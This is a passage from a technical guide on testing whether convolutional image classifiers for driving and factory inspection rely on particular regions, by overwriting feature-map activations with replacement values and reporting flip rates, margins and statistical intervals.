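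The European Patent Office's search report cites Bosch's earlier Grid Saliency paper with the codes X and I, for novelty and inventive step. The examiner must still decide whether these objections hold. Grid Saliency fills in pixels with a constant colour, so the replacement values are one of the main differences between the two methods. The Chinese grant, published on 12 May 2026, includes the choice by cosine distance in its main claim. Neither the abstract nor the claims report measurements, so whether the nearest contrast image gives more reliable results than a random one remains open.

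### Optimised values

The tester can use an optimiser to search for any values of the chosen units that change the class, instead of taking values from data. Such values nearly always exist, and finding them is little evidence of what the network uses.

The example network makes this easy to calculate. If the weights for the two classes differ by 0.1 in every channel, moving all 14,336 units by a small amount $\delta$ in the harmful direction lowers the lead by

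$$\frac{14{,}336\times 0.1}{196}\,\delta\approx 7.3\,\delta$$

A shift of 0.37 per unit is enough to remove the lead of 2.7. Since the head gives every cell equal weight, the same shift in any other 28 cells would do the same, including cells that show only sky. (Units at zero can't fall any further in a rectified layer, which makes the optimiser's task harder but not impossible.)

The same thing happens when an optimiser changes pixels. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) note that standard gradient-based methods tend to produce adversarial examples, in which changes too small to see greatly alter the prediction. Their method searches within a compact representation of images, so it considers plausible images rather than arbitrary pixel values. Wagner's (2019) poster from Bosch's AI research centre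 also covers defences against such "adversarial evidence".

### Keeping activations below their original values

One defence is to let an alteration remove evidence but not create it. Bosch's *Method and device for ascertaining an explanation map*, granted in the United States as US 11,783,190, applies this rule when searching for the smallest set of pixels that leads to the same classification. If $x$ is the original image, $s$ the altered one and $h_l$ the activations in layer $l$, the condition is

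$$h_l(s)\le h_l(x)\quad\text{for every layer } l$$

The comparison applies to each unit separately. If a unit had an activation of 2 for the original image, the altered image may give it 1 or 2 but not 4. This stops the search from producing a pattern that activates new features.

Bosch describes three ways to enforce the condition. The first adds a penalty for every activation above its original value, which permits slight violations if they improve the result enough. The second reduces each activation that is too high to its original value during the search. The third leaves the activation unchanged but sets its gradient to zero, so that the unit does not influence the next step of the search.

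The patent covers alterations to images, but the rule can also be applied to replacement values. If $q$ is the value from a contrast image, the tester can use

$$b=\min(a,q)$$

If the original activations are 5, 0 and 2 and the contrast values are 1, 4 and 2, taking the smaller value in each pair gives replacements of 1, 0 and 2. The contrast image can therefore weaken the channels that respond to the pedestrian but cannot add activation for a cyclist.

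Setting units to zero at conv5_3 satisfies the rule in that layer, because rectified activations are never below zero, but it may break the rule in later layers. If a unit in a fully connected layer has a negative weight for an altered channel, the unit's activation rises when that channel falls to zero. With the original VGG-16 head, the tester should check the fully connected layers as well. This cannot happen in the example network, which has no rectified layers after conv5_3.

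The rule that no activation may increase doesn't make the altered map realistic. For example, reducing only the channels for a person's legs leaves a combination that few photographs would produce. The rule can also hide real effects, because removing an obstacle from a real scene would reveal the road behind it and increase the activations for road. Bosch proposes using the method to show rejected parts to an operator, who decides whether they are really defective, but the patent gives no measurements of whether this helps.

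A later Bosch patent, *System and method to alter an image* (Munoz Delgado, 2025), limits the alteration differently. Its method changes an image to bring it closer to a chosen class, while an additional term keeps the difference in filter activations between the original and altered images close to an average difference. Activations may therefore rise, but the term penalizes unusually large changes.

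### Measuring how unusual the altered map is

The tester can also check directly whether the head has received something unfamiliar. In the example network, the head uses only the 512 channel averages, which form a list $z$. From a few thousand unaltered images, the tester calculates the mean $\bar z$ of these lists and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the channels vary together. The distance of an altered map from normal is

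$$D^2=(z-\bar z)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\bar z)$$

If the channels for heads and legs usually rise and fall together, a map with high leg activation and no head activation has a large distance $D$, even when each value is common on its own. The tester compares $D$ with the distances of unaltered images that were not used to calculate $\bar z$ and $\Sigma$. If $D$ is larger than 99% of those distances, a flip is weak evidence that the region mattered.

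A small distance does not prove that the alteration is realistic, because the averages contain no information about position. If the head has several layers, the tester should also calculate the distance at a later layer, where an unusual combination may have a larger effect.

### Editing the image instead

The most natural replacement is a realistic image without the object. An inpainting program, a generative model that fills a gap in a picture to match its surroundings, can produce one. Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Removing Input Features Using Generative Models*, built such a program into three heatmap methods that had removed parts of an image by greying, blurring or similar means. They reported that the images were more plausible and that the heatmaps scored better on measures such as object location and depended less on the method's settings.

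Inpainting also solves the leakage problem, because the network processes the edited image from the first layer and no cell retains information from the original region. However, the program only guesses at the filling, so it may paint another person onto the pavement or leave a faint texture that the classifier detects. Like layer masking, inpainting does not show which units the head uses.

*Simple Localized Counterfactuals* (Carlyn, 2026) tries to restrict realistic edits to a region by using a soft mask, which can partially alter some places and varies in size with the image. The mask, which is derived from gradients, located the relevant area better than other heatmap-based masks on 100 images from a task with zebras and sorrel horses, and about as well on a set of bird photographs. For a region test, the tester should supply the mask, because deriving it from the network's own gradients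 is circular in the same way as choosing a region from the network's heatmap.

An edit can also be gradual. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions* (Penzel, 2026) changes a property of an image step by step and tracks the network's output until the class flips. One test compares three networks that distinguish cats from dogs: an unbiased one, one trained only on dark cats and light dogs, and one trained on the opposite combination. The researchers therefore know which networks should depend on fur colour. Gradual changes show whether the margin declines steadily before a flip or jumps suddenly. A sudden jump at a barely visible edit would be a reason to suspect an artefact. The paper also uses photographs of real changes, which require no generator.

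Street scenes are harder to edit than portraits of animals because they contain many objects. Zemni (2023), in *OCTET Object Aware Counterfactual Explanations*, reports that earlier methods work poorly on such scenes and represents the image so that individual objects are easier to change. This suits questions about a particular pedestrian or vehicle. The edited scene is still the generator's reconstruction, so the tester should first confirm that the classifier gives the unedited reconstruction the same label as the original photograph, with a similar margin.

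### Recommended replacements for driving and inspection

In vehicle development, the best main replacement is usually a set of contrast images of similar places without the object. A recording of the same street from another drive is ideal, and a frame from a few seconds earlier may work if the vehicle was stationary. Traffic, light and weather differ between recordings, so the tester should align the images and compare several. The position-specific mean is a useful second replacement because it doesn't require a matching scene. Inpainting is worth the extra work for results that affect a safety decision, because it also removes leaked information.

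Realistic replacements are much easier to obtain on a production line. The camera and holder are fixed, so the cells from a good part of the same type at the same station usually match those from the defective part almost exactly outside the defect. The tester should use several good parts and add the mean over good parts at each position as a second replacement. To test whether the network relies on the holder, the tester should take the replacement cells from images with a different holder. Better still, the factory can photograph the same part in both holders, which changes the real scene and requires no artificial values.

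In both fields, the tester should use at least two kinds of replacement and choose them before seeing any results. One kind, such as zero or the minimum rule, should remove activation without adding evidence, and another should take its values from real images. Two contrast images count as one kind because both can add evidence in the same way. The tester should report the resulting class and margin for each kind, even when the class did not change.

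In the invented pedestrian example, replacing the region's cells with zeros lowers the margin from 2.7 to −0.3, and replacing them with cells from an empty road lowers it to 0.1. The region therefore contributes strongly to the margin, but whether the classification flips depends on the replacement.

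## Running the test and reading the result

Once the region, layer, channels and replacement values are fixed, each alteration needs only one run of the head. Most of the effort goes into the comparisons, because the prediction can flip for reasons other than the network's reliance on the region.

### The procedure

1. Run the network on the image. Record the predicted class, its margin and the strongest rival.
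2. Run the removal test by overwriting the chosen units inside the region.
3. Run the keep-only test by overwriting the units outside the region instead. Then overwrite all the cells at once, as a baseline.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on control regions in the same image, and then repeat everything with a second kind of replacement value.
5. For every run, record whether the class flipped, which class took its place, and how far the margin moved.
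6. Repeat the procedure over many images with the same settings.

The baseline in step 3 is the network's output when it has no information about the original image. If that output is already the original class, a keep-only test can't show that the region supports the class, because keeping no region at all would give the same result. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) covers the same case for tests on pixels, where the smallest set of pixels that preserves the label is the empty set.

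A control region should have the same size and shape as the region of interest, be about as far from the border, and not overlap with the region of interest. Its content should be irrelevant to the label. For a pedestrian, a stretch of empty road is a reasonable control, but the pavement is a poor one because the classifier may use it as a shortcut. If altering a control region flips the class, either the alteration disrupts the network or the classifier relies on that region. Using several controls helps to distinguish the two, since disruption should flip the class for most of them and a shortcut for only some.

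On production lines, a good part looks almost the same as a defective one outside the defect. Overwriting a control region with values from the good part therefore changes very little and is unlikely to flip the classification. A better control is a harmless difference between the two parts, such as an oil mark, that changes the feature map about as much as the defect does.

With ten control regions and two kinds of replacement, one image takes 2 × 2 × 11 = 44 runs of the head, plus two baselines.

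### A worked example with a cracked part

The numbers in this example are invented. An inspection network with the classes "OK" and "not OK" labels a cracked part "not OK" with a margin of 2.0. It has the same head as the example network, so the margin is a sum of contributions. The crack region contributes 2.6, the other cells −0.2, and the constants $\beta_c$ −0.4. In a good part, the cells at the crack's position contribute 0.3 and the other cells again contribute −0.2.

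| Alteration | Calculation | Margin of "not OK" | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 − 0.6 | 2.0 | |
| Crack region set to zero | 0 − 0.6 | −0.6 | Yes |
| Crack region taken from good parts | 0.3 − 0.6 | −0.3 | Yes |
| Control region (contributes 0.1) set to zero | 2.0 − 0.1 | 1.9 | No |
| Everything except the crack region set to zero | 2.6 − 0.4 | 2.2 | No |
| Everything except the control region set to zero | 0.1 − 0.4 | −0.3 | Yes |
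| All cells set to zero (baseline) | −0.4 | −0.4 | Yes |

Both replacements flip the class, and the control region hardly affects the margin. The crack region alone is also enough to preserve the label, while the control region is not. These results are good evidence that the decision depends on the crack.

Now suppose the part has a second crack that also contributes 2.6, raising the margin to 4.6. Setting either crack region to zero leaves a margin of 2.0, so the class flips only when both are set to zero, which lowers the margin to −0.6. A tester who zeroed one region at a time and recorded only flips would wrongly conclude that the network ignores both cracks.

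The decision may therefore depend on a region even if altering that region alone doesn't flip it. The tester should also alter candidate regions together. Five regions have only 31 combinations, so trying all of them is practical.

### When the test adds nothing to a class activation map

For a head like the example's, the tester can calculate the result of zeroing a region without running the test. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced class activation mapping, show that the class score is the sum of the map over all cells. In the notation used here, with the average pooling written out,

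$$s_c=\beta_c+\sum_{i,j}M_c(i,j),\qquad M_c(i,j)=\frac{1}{196}\sum_k w_{c,k}\,a(i,j,k)$$

where $M_c$ is the map for class $c$. Zhou and colleagues set the constant $\beta_c$ to zero because it made little difference to accuracy. Setting all channels in region $R$ to zero removes the region's terms from the sum and leaves the constant unchanged:

$$s'_c=\beta_c+\sum_{(i,j)\notin R}M_c(i,j)=s_c-\sum_{(i,j)\in R}M_c(i,j)$$

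The score for class $c$ falls by exactly the region's total in $M_c$. The same is true of every other class, so the lead of $c$ over another class $d$ falls by the region's total in $M_c$ minus its total in $M_d$, which is 2.6 in the crack example.

Setting the region to zero at the last convolutional layer therefore gives the tester no information beyond the maps, provided the tester has the map for every class in its original units. An on-screen heatmap is usually not enough, because the software often rescales the values and shows only one class. If the replacement values come from a contrast image instead, the tester can calculate each new class score by subtracting the region's share of the original map and adding the same region's share of the contrast image's map.

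The test does add information if the head isn't linear. For example, global max pooling keeps only the largest activation of each channel. If two cracks activate a channel at 5.0 and 4.8, removing the stronger one lowers the pooled value by only 0.2. Zhou and colleagues compared global average and max pooling in GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, and found similar error rates on ImageNet, 35.0% and 35.6%. Accuracy therefore doesn't reliably indicate how a network will respond when a region is missing.

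The original VGG-16 head also has max pooling, followed by fully connected layers with rectification, so the tester has to run it to find how an alteration changes the output. The tester also has to run the network after altering an earlier layer such as conv3_3, even with the example's linear head, because the remaining convolutional layers process the altered values before the head averages them.

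### Necessary and sufficient regions

A region is necessary for a decision if the removal test changes the class, and sufficient if the keep-only test doesn't. Kelly and Chockler use equivalent definitions for pixels and call a smallest set that is both necessary and sufficient "complete". Language-model researchers make the same distinction. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing models that score text, separates tests for components that must be intact from tests for components that can change the decision on their own.

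Both properties depend on the replacement values, so "necessary" means necessary when those values take the region's place. The two tests have four possible combined outcomes:

| Removal test | Keep-only test | Reading | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class changes | Class stays | The region is necessary and sufficient | The replacement values are unrealistic or favour another class, or the region's cells also carry information about the surroundings |
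| Class changes | Class changes | The region is necessary, but the network also needs something outside it | Any alteration of this size changes the class, in which case control regions flip it too |
| Class stays | Class stays | The region is sufficient, but something else also supports the label | Cells outside the region still carry information about it, or the baseline already gives this class |
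| Class stays | Class changes | The region is neither necessary nor sufficient | The region contributes to the margin, but too little to decide the class in either test |

A result in the last row does not prove that the region is irrelevant. Suppose the region contributes 1.0, the other cells 1.6 and the constants −1.2, for a margin of 1.4. Setting the region to zero leaves 0.4, and setting the other cells to zero instead leaves −0.2. The region is neither necessary nor sufficient, but removing it cuts the margin by more than two thirds.

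A keep-only test also removes any evidence against the label, which can make a region appear more decisive than it is. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybird was enough for a ResNet-50 to output "ladybug". When they added a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20), the label changed to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph, the label was "ladybug" again. The tester should therefore repeat the keep-only test with a slightly larger and a slightly smaller region.

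Kelly and Chockler also prove that if restoring parts of the original image could never change a correct "ladybug" back to something else, every necessary region must overlap every sufficient one. Removing a region that doesn't overlap a sufficient one would leave the sufficient region intact, so the label would not change. If a tester finds a necessary region and a sufficient one that don't overlap, this seeming contradiction means that either the image contains evidence against the label or the alterations have disrupted the network.

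In an invented example, this happens without any disruption. Regions A and B each contribute 1.0 to the margin, a third region contributes −1.5, and the constants cancel out, so the margin is 0.5. Removing B changes the class, so B is necessary, but A alone gives a margin of 1.0, so A is sufficient.

Preserving the label is also a weak requirement when there are many classes. Kelly and Chockler describe a photo of a washbasin that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly with 60% confidence. A small set of its pixels preserved the label, but with only 4% confidence. Across three networks and three datasets, the sets their program found sufficient for the label covered about 4% of the image on average. Sets that were also necessary and reproduced the original confidence covered about 53%. A tester who reports that a region is sufficient should therefore also report the remaining margin.

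The new class can also be informative. When Kelly and Chockler masked the muzzle of a colobus monkey, the label changed to "guenon", another monkey. The network evidently used the muzzle to identify the species, but could still recognize a monkey from the rest of the photograph. An inspection network can give similar clues only if it has separate classes for different defects, rather than just "OK" and "not OK".

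### Images with several sufficient regions

The two cracks are redundant, meaning that either can support the label without the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to replacing activations inside networks, uses logic gates to explain the problem. If either A or B is enough to produce the output, removing one has no effect, but restoring either one to an otherwise altered network brings the output back. If the output needs both A and B, removing either one changes it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. Removal tests can therefore miss redundant regions, and keep-only tests can miss regions that work only in combination.

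Redundancy also occurs in ordinary photographs. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images in which a small patch was enough for the network to recognise an object, but removing that patch didn't reduce its confidence. To find out how common this is, Shitole, Li and colleagues divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 7 by 7 patches (*One Explanation is Not Enough*, 2020). They then used a VGG network to search each image for minimal sufficient explanations, which are combinations of patches that preserve at least 90% of the original confidence, but no longer do so if any patch is removed.

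About 80% of the images had such a combination of at most ten patches, or 20% of the image. In the widest search, when combinations could not overlap, 79% of the images had only one and 18% had two to four. These shares imply an average of about 1.2 per image, which doesn't seem to fit the paper's figure of 1.87. When combinations could share one patch, 31% of the images had two to five. The search didn't try every combination, so it may have missed some. Even so, redundancy is common enough that a removal test that doesn't flip the prediction needs to be paired with a keep-only test.

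Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, applied a similar search to 13 networks and 5,000 images. For VGG19, they found an average of 6.9 sufficient combinations per image, each with about seven of the 49 patches. Shitole and colleagues found far fewer, probably in part because their combinations could overlap less.

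They also removed patches from each combination and counted the subsets that preserved at least half of the original confidence. A higher count means that confidence declines more gradually as patches are removed. VGG19 had about 330 such subsets per image, and the transformer Swin-T had about 7,270.

Much of the difference came from how a network rescales its activations. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, while layer normalisation rescales across channels. When Jiang and colleagues replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation in a version of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the count fell from about 3,090 to 670. They suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong channels dominate, so the network combines evidence more like a logical "and" or "or" than a sum. In such networks, the margin may hardly change until the tester alters several regions together.

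Both studies covered pixels, so the numbers could differ for alterations to a feature map. Their results are still relevant to how a tester should present the outcome to other engineers. Shitole and colleagues asked 60 students to predict which of two partly covered images would leave the network more confident. Students who saw several sufficient regions, and the effect of removing patches from each, averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10. Those who saw one of two kinds of heatmap averaged 5.4 or 5.3, depending on the kind, which is hardly better than guessing.

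### Why margins are more informative than flips

Whether the class flips depends on both the region's contribution and the original margin. In the crack example, the region contributes 2.6 with or without a second crack, but removing it flips the class only when there is no second crack. The change in the margin shows the dependence in both cases, at least with a linear head.

The probability is a less suitable measure of confidence than the margin $m$, because it hardly changes when the margin is large. With two classes, the usual conversion is $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$. Removing a contribution of 2.6 from a margin of 2.0 leaves −0.6 and lowers the probability from 88% to 35%. Removing the same contribution from a margin of 10 leaves 7.4 and lowers the probability only from 99.995% to 99.94%.

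Gradual alterations provide more information. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler measure the effect of a gradual image edit as the average size of the change in the network's output per step. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step.

In an experiment with cats and dogs, researchers darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog in an image. The two biased networks, trained on opposite links between fur colour and animal, both changed their label to follow the colour. The unbiased network still output "dog", but its score was 0.0099, close to the biased networks' 0.0109 and 0.0110, so its output also responded to the colour. Counting only label changes would have missed this. The unbiased network differed more from the biased ones over all the test images of dark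 cats, scoring 0.0015 against their 0.0047 and 0.0031.

Penzel and Denzler also blended coloured patches into photographs of melanomas, which is closer to a region test because each patch has a definite position. In some of their training data, the patches appeared only beside harmless moles. A ResNet18 trained on these data scored 0.0053 on average, and its average output changed to "harmless" as the patches became more opaque. The same kind of network trained without patches scored 0.0006.

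To separate systematic changes from noise, they shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and compare the score of the real sequence with those of the shuffled ones. A statistically significant effect can still be very small. Darkening the background in the dog photograph produced a significant change in all three networks, although one of the scores was only 0.00006 and no class flipped. An earlier preprint of the paper, from 2025, reports that background changes did not flip the class on average over ten images, but did flip it for some individual images at the strongest settings. Even the unbiased network labelled some dogs as cats, perhaps because the edit also altered the animals.

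Another reason for using several steps, according to the preprint, is that an effect can reverse. As a young person's hair is changed from brown to grey to platinum blonde, a network that estimates age may give a higher age for the grey hair, then a lower one for the platinum blonde. Comparing only the first and last images would miss this.

The same approach works inside a feature map. For the units in the region, the tester gradually mixes the original activation $a$ with the replacement value $b$:

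$$a_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,b,\qquad \lambda=0,\ 0.1,\ \dots,\ 1$$

With a linear head and two classes, the margin changes in a straight line. As the tester reduces the crack region to zero, the margin is $2.0-2.6\lambda$, so the class flips at $\lambda\approx0.77$. A head with several layers may produce a curve instead. If the margin stays at 2.0 until $\lambda=0.9$ and then drops suddenly, the tester should check whether control regions show the same drop before attributing the flip to the missing crack. The shuffling test is less useful here, because a network without randomness responds smoothly to small steps, and even a negligible effect would be statistically significant.

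In their preprint, Penzel and Denzler argue for altering images rather than internal values, because people can inspect an edited image but not altered activations, and because one channel may respond to several properties. Both are good reasons to check a few results with edited images. They also point out that two images may have identical internal values if they differ only in a property the network hasn't learned, so a tester can't alter that property internally. This limitation matters less for a region test, because if a cracked and an uncracked surface produce the same activations, swapping the activations doesn't change the output, and the tester correctly concludes that the network doesn't use the crack.

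### Reporting a flip rate

The main result for a set of images is the flip rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes after the alteration. The set should include only images that contain the region of interest and that the network labelled correctly before the alteration. Images it labelled incorrectly are also worth testing, but their flip rate measures something different and should be reported separately.

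Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the defect flips the class in 130 of 200 images, a rate of 65%. Because 200 images are only a sample, the report should include a confidence interval. The Wilson interval works well even for small samples and for rates close to 0% or 100%:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of images, and $z=1.96$ for a 95% interval. For 130 flips in 200 images, the interval runs from 58% to 71%. If removing a control region causes 14 flips in 200 images, the rate is 7%, with an interval from 4% to 11%.

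The two rates come from the same images, so the tester should compare them image by image. Some images have small margins and flip easily whichever region the tester alters, and a paired comparison takes this into account. It needs the following counts:

| | Control region flips the class | Control region doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect region flips the class** | 10 | 120 |
| **Defect region doesn't** | 4 | 66 |

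The 76 images in which both alterations have the same effect don't show which region matters more, so McNemar's test leaves them out. In the other 124, the classification flips only under the defect-region alteration 120 times and only under the control-region alteration 4 times. If the two regions were equally influential, each would account for about half of these flips, and a split this uneven would be practically impossible by chance.

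With $u=120$ and $v=4$, the difference between the flip rates and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\frac{u-v}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{u+v-\frac{(u-v)^2}{n}}$$

which gives 58 percentage points, with an interval from 51 to 65. If each image has several control regions, the tester can instead take 1 or 0 for the defect region, subtract the share of control regions that flipped the class, and average the results over all images.

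Rare defects often leave too few images for a firm conclusion. Suppose that, out of 40 images, 9 change class only when the defect region is altered and 2 only when the control region is altered. If the two regions were equally influential, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance 6.5% of the time. Even if none of 30 images changes class, the true rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

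These calculations assume that the images are independent. Frames from one drive, or parts from one batch, tend to give similar results. If each drive supplies $q$ frames whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the sample is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(q-1)\rho}$$

independent images. For 200 frames from ten drives and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 19, and the interval around a flip rate of 65% widens to between 43% and 82%. Adding more drives helps far more than adding frames from the same ones.

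Flip rates are also hard to compare between networks, because a network with larger margins flips less often even if it depends on the region just as much. The tester should therefore report the typical drop in margin alongside the flip rate. Scores have different scales in different networks, so it is useful to divide the drop by the original margin. In the crack example, setting the crack region to zero gives 2.6/2.0 = 130%, and setting the control region to zero gives 5%. Any value above 100% means the class flipped. With two cracks, removing one gives 2.6/4.6 = 57%, which is too little for a flip but far more than the control region's 2%.

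## Checking that the test itself can be trusted

A region test can be wrong in two ways. It can miss a shortcut that a decision relies on, or it can raise a false alarm by suggesting a shortcut that the network doesn't use. Testers can't count either error on ordinary photographs, because nobody knows what the network relied on. They need cases where this is known, and they usually have to create them.

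No published study gives miss and false-alarm rates for the full region test. Most of the related evidence is about heatmaps, although a few experiments altered internal values.

### Planting a shortcut

The usual approach is to train two networks that differ only in their training data. In a factory, engineers could add a small mark to the corner of most images of defective parts for one network and leave the same images unmarked for the other. For driving, they could place most cyclists in front of trees and most pedestrians in front of buildings for one network, and use random backgrounds for the other.

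Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler trained a tiny network to tell a box from a cross. Seven small patterns appeared in every box and in no cross, so any one of them was enough to separate the classes. Each pattern's presence predicted at least 97.8% of the variation in the network's output. But the network had only one filter, and inspecting it showed that it matched just one of the seven patterns. Reimers and colleagues did not alter internal values, but a network this small is a good first trial for a region test because the tester can see from the filter which pattern the network uses.

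In a larger network, the tester has to confirm the shortcut by editing images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a score for this. If $j$ is the class tied to the mark and $x$ is an image without it, the score is

$$\text{score}=P\bigl(\text{label of } x \text{ with the mark added}=j \;\big|\; \text{label of } x\neq j\bigr)$$

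A network counted as relying on the mark if it scored above 0.85. A normal network had to score below 0.1 for every class and every planted cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding the mark to 200 images of good parts changes the label from "OK" to "not OK" in 188 images for the network meant to rely on the mark and in 6 for the normal one. The scores are 188/200 = 0.94 and 6/200 = 0.03, so the pair is suitable.

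*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) instead compares a network's accuracy on test images with and without the shortcut. This accuracy gap is easy to calculate, but it describes the network as a whole. The score uses the individual images whose label the mark changes, which are the cases the tester needs.

The confirming edit should differ from the alteration in the region test, since otherwise both could agree only because they share a flaw. For example, *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) checks heatmaps against inpainting and texture changes that it kept out of the method's development. In a factory, the best confirmation is to put the mark on real parts and photograph them again.

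The tester then alters the corner in several kinds of image:

| Image | Label from the network with the shortcut | Expected result of altering the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Good part with the mark | "not OK" | The label changes to "OK" |
| Defective part with the mark | "not OK" | The label may stay, because the defect can also support it |
| Good part without the mark | "OK" | The label stays |

Altering the corner should make little difference to the clean network on any of these images. The second row is the hardest case for a removal test, and leaving it out would understate the miss rate. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that replacing any one of several components can flip a decision even though removing any one of them does not. The keep-only test should reveal the mark in such images, so the tester should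 validate both the removal and keep-only forms.

### Weak shortcuts and cheaper cases

Real shortcuts are often weaker than a mark that decides nearly every label, so the tester should train a series of networks with the mark in, say, 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the defective images. The effect of altering the corner should grow with the networks' confirmed reliance on the mark.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes such a series. It planted a coloured patch in the corner of a varying share of dog images, and its heatmaps concentrated more on the patch as that share rose. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), networks relied less on the real content of face photographs as a planted shortcut became more common, so the importance assigned to that content should have fallen. But PCBM, which imitates a network with a simpler model based on named concepts, tended to assign the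 content more importance as accuracy on clean images fell (a correlation of −0.84). The assigned importance rose sharply when the shortcut was present in all the training images and the network's accuracy on clean images had collapsed.

Both experiments scored explanations rather than internal alterations, but a region test can fail in a similar way. Dividing the drop in margin by the original margin gives very large values when the original margin is close to zero. A drop of 0.2 is 10% of a margin of 2.0 but 1,000% of a margin of 0.02. The tester should check that a higher ratio doesn't merely reflect a smaller original margin.

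Training dozens of networks takes a lot of computation. With the example network, engineers can use far less by keeping the convolutional layers and retraining only the linear head on stored feature maps. A shortcut learned this way can use only what the existing channels already respond to, so a few fully trained networks are still necessary. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) similarly starts from an already trained network. It makes a minimal edit, so that it is known which internal alterations give misleading results, and then scores methods for detecting them. This keeps the known case close to the network in use.

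### How explanations did on planted shortcuts

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They tested heatmaps, concept scores and rankings of influential training images, but did not alter internal units.

They compared each heatmap with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. For dog photographs with the tag, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. A tester looking at these maps would have suspected the network that didn't rely on the tag at least as strongly as the one that did. The concept scores produced fewer false alarms but could reveal a shortcut only if the user had thought to include it among the concepts.

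Two hundred people then rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who didn't know about the possible cues gave classifiers with a shortcut a median rating of 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation. Among participants who knew about the cues, only the group shown concept scores rejected these classifiers, with a median rating of 2.

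*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes, more favourably, that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. It proposes a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task. But even if the measure separates networks that have a shortcut from those that don't, a person with only one network may not be able to tell which kind it is.

Region tests can use the same experimental design, but they also have the same difficulty with unknown shortcuts, because a tester who never suspects the corner won't alter it. Region tests have one advantage, since altering the whole background would also remove a blur that nobody had noticed. But such a large alteration is more likely to disrupt the network, and the result would not show whether the blur or the scenery mattered.

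Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found another source of false alarms. They trained ten VGG-16 networks on versions of a skin-cancer dataset in which 0% to 90% of the melanoma images contained an inserted microscope artefact. Their method, ICON, calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the correct class. The artefact's share of the importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43% across the ten networks.

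They then took the clean network, which was trained on images without the artefact, and changed only the audit images, varying the correlation between artefact and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. At every correlation, ICON assigned the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the artefact from the activations, assigned it up to 12%. The early layers of both kinds of network encoded the artefact because it was in the picture, but the clean network filtered it out in later layers.

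Rane and colleagues compute their score from internal values without altering them. A region test alters those values and measures the effect on the output, so it is less likely to mistake information that is merely present for information the network uses. The choice of test images can still distort the result, because it affects the replacement values. If 90% of the images have a mark in the corner, the channel mean there will closely resemble the mark. Overwriting the corner with that mean leaves most of the shortcut in place, so the test misses it. The tester should therefore hold the network fixed, vary the share of marked images, and check that the result stays the same.

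### Objects with removable parts

A planted mark shows whether the test detects one irrelevant cue, but not whether it correctly ranks the parts of a real object. To check the ranking, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, created 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and the software can render the same bird with any of these parts removed.

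The networks were also trained on images with missing parts, such as birds without beaks. This largely removes the risk that the label changes just because the altered image is unusual. The effect of removing a part then serves as the known answer, although it describes each part separately and doesn't capture combinations of parts.

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, nearly all of them with heatmaps or similar importance scores. Two of their checks resemble the forms of the region test. The preservation check keeps only the parts that an explanation marks as important and counts how often the label stays the same. The deletion check removes those parts and counts how often it changes. A third check compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with the actual drops in the class score:

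$$SD=\frac12+\frac{\bar\rho}{2}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average rank correlation. A score of 0.5 therefore means no relationship.

In *SIC* (2025), four classifiers designed to be interpretable all scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on the deletion check. On the ranking, the patch-based network BagNet scored 0.76 (a correlation of 0.52), while ProtoPNet, which compares image patches with stored examples, scored 0.24 (a correlation of −0.52). An explanation can therefore find a set of parts that decides the label but rank them in the wrong order. For a region test, this is a reason to validate the size of the margin drop separately from the flips.

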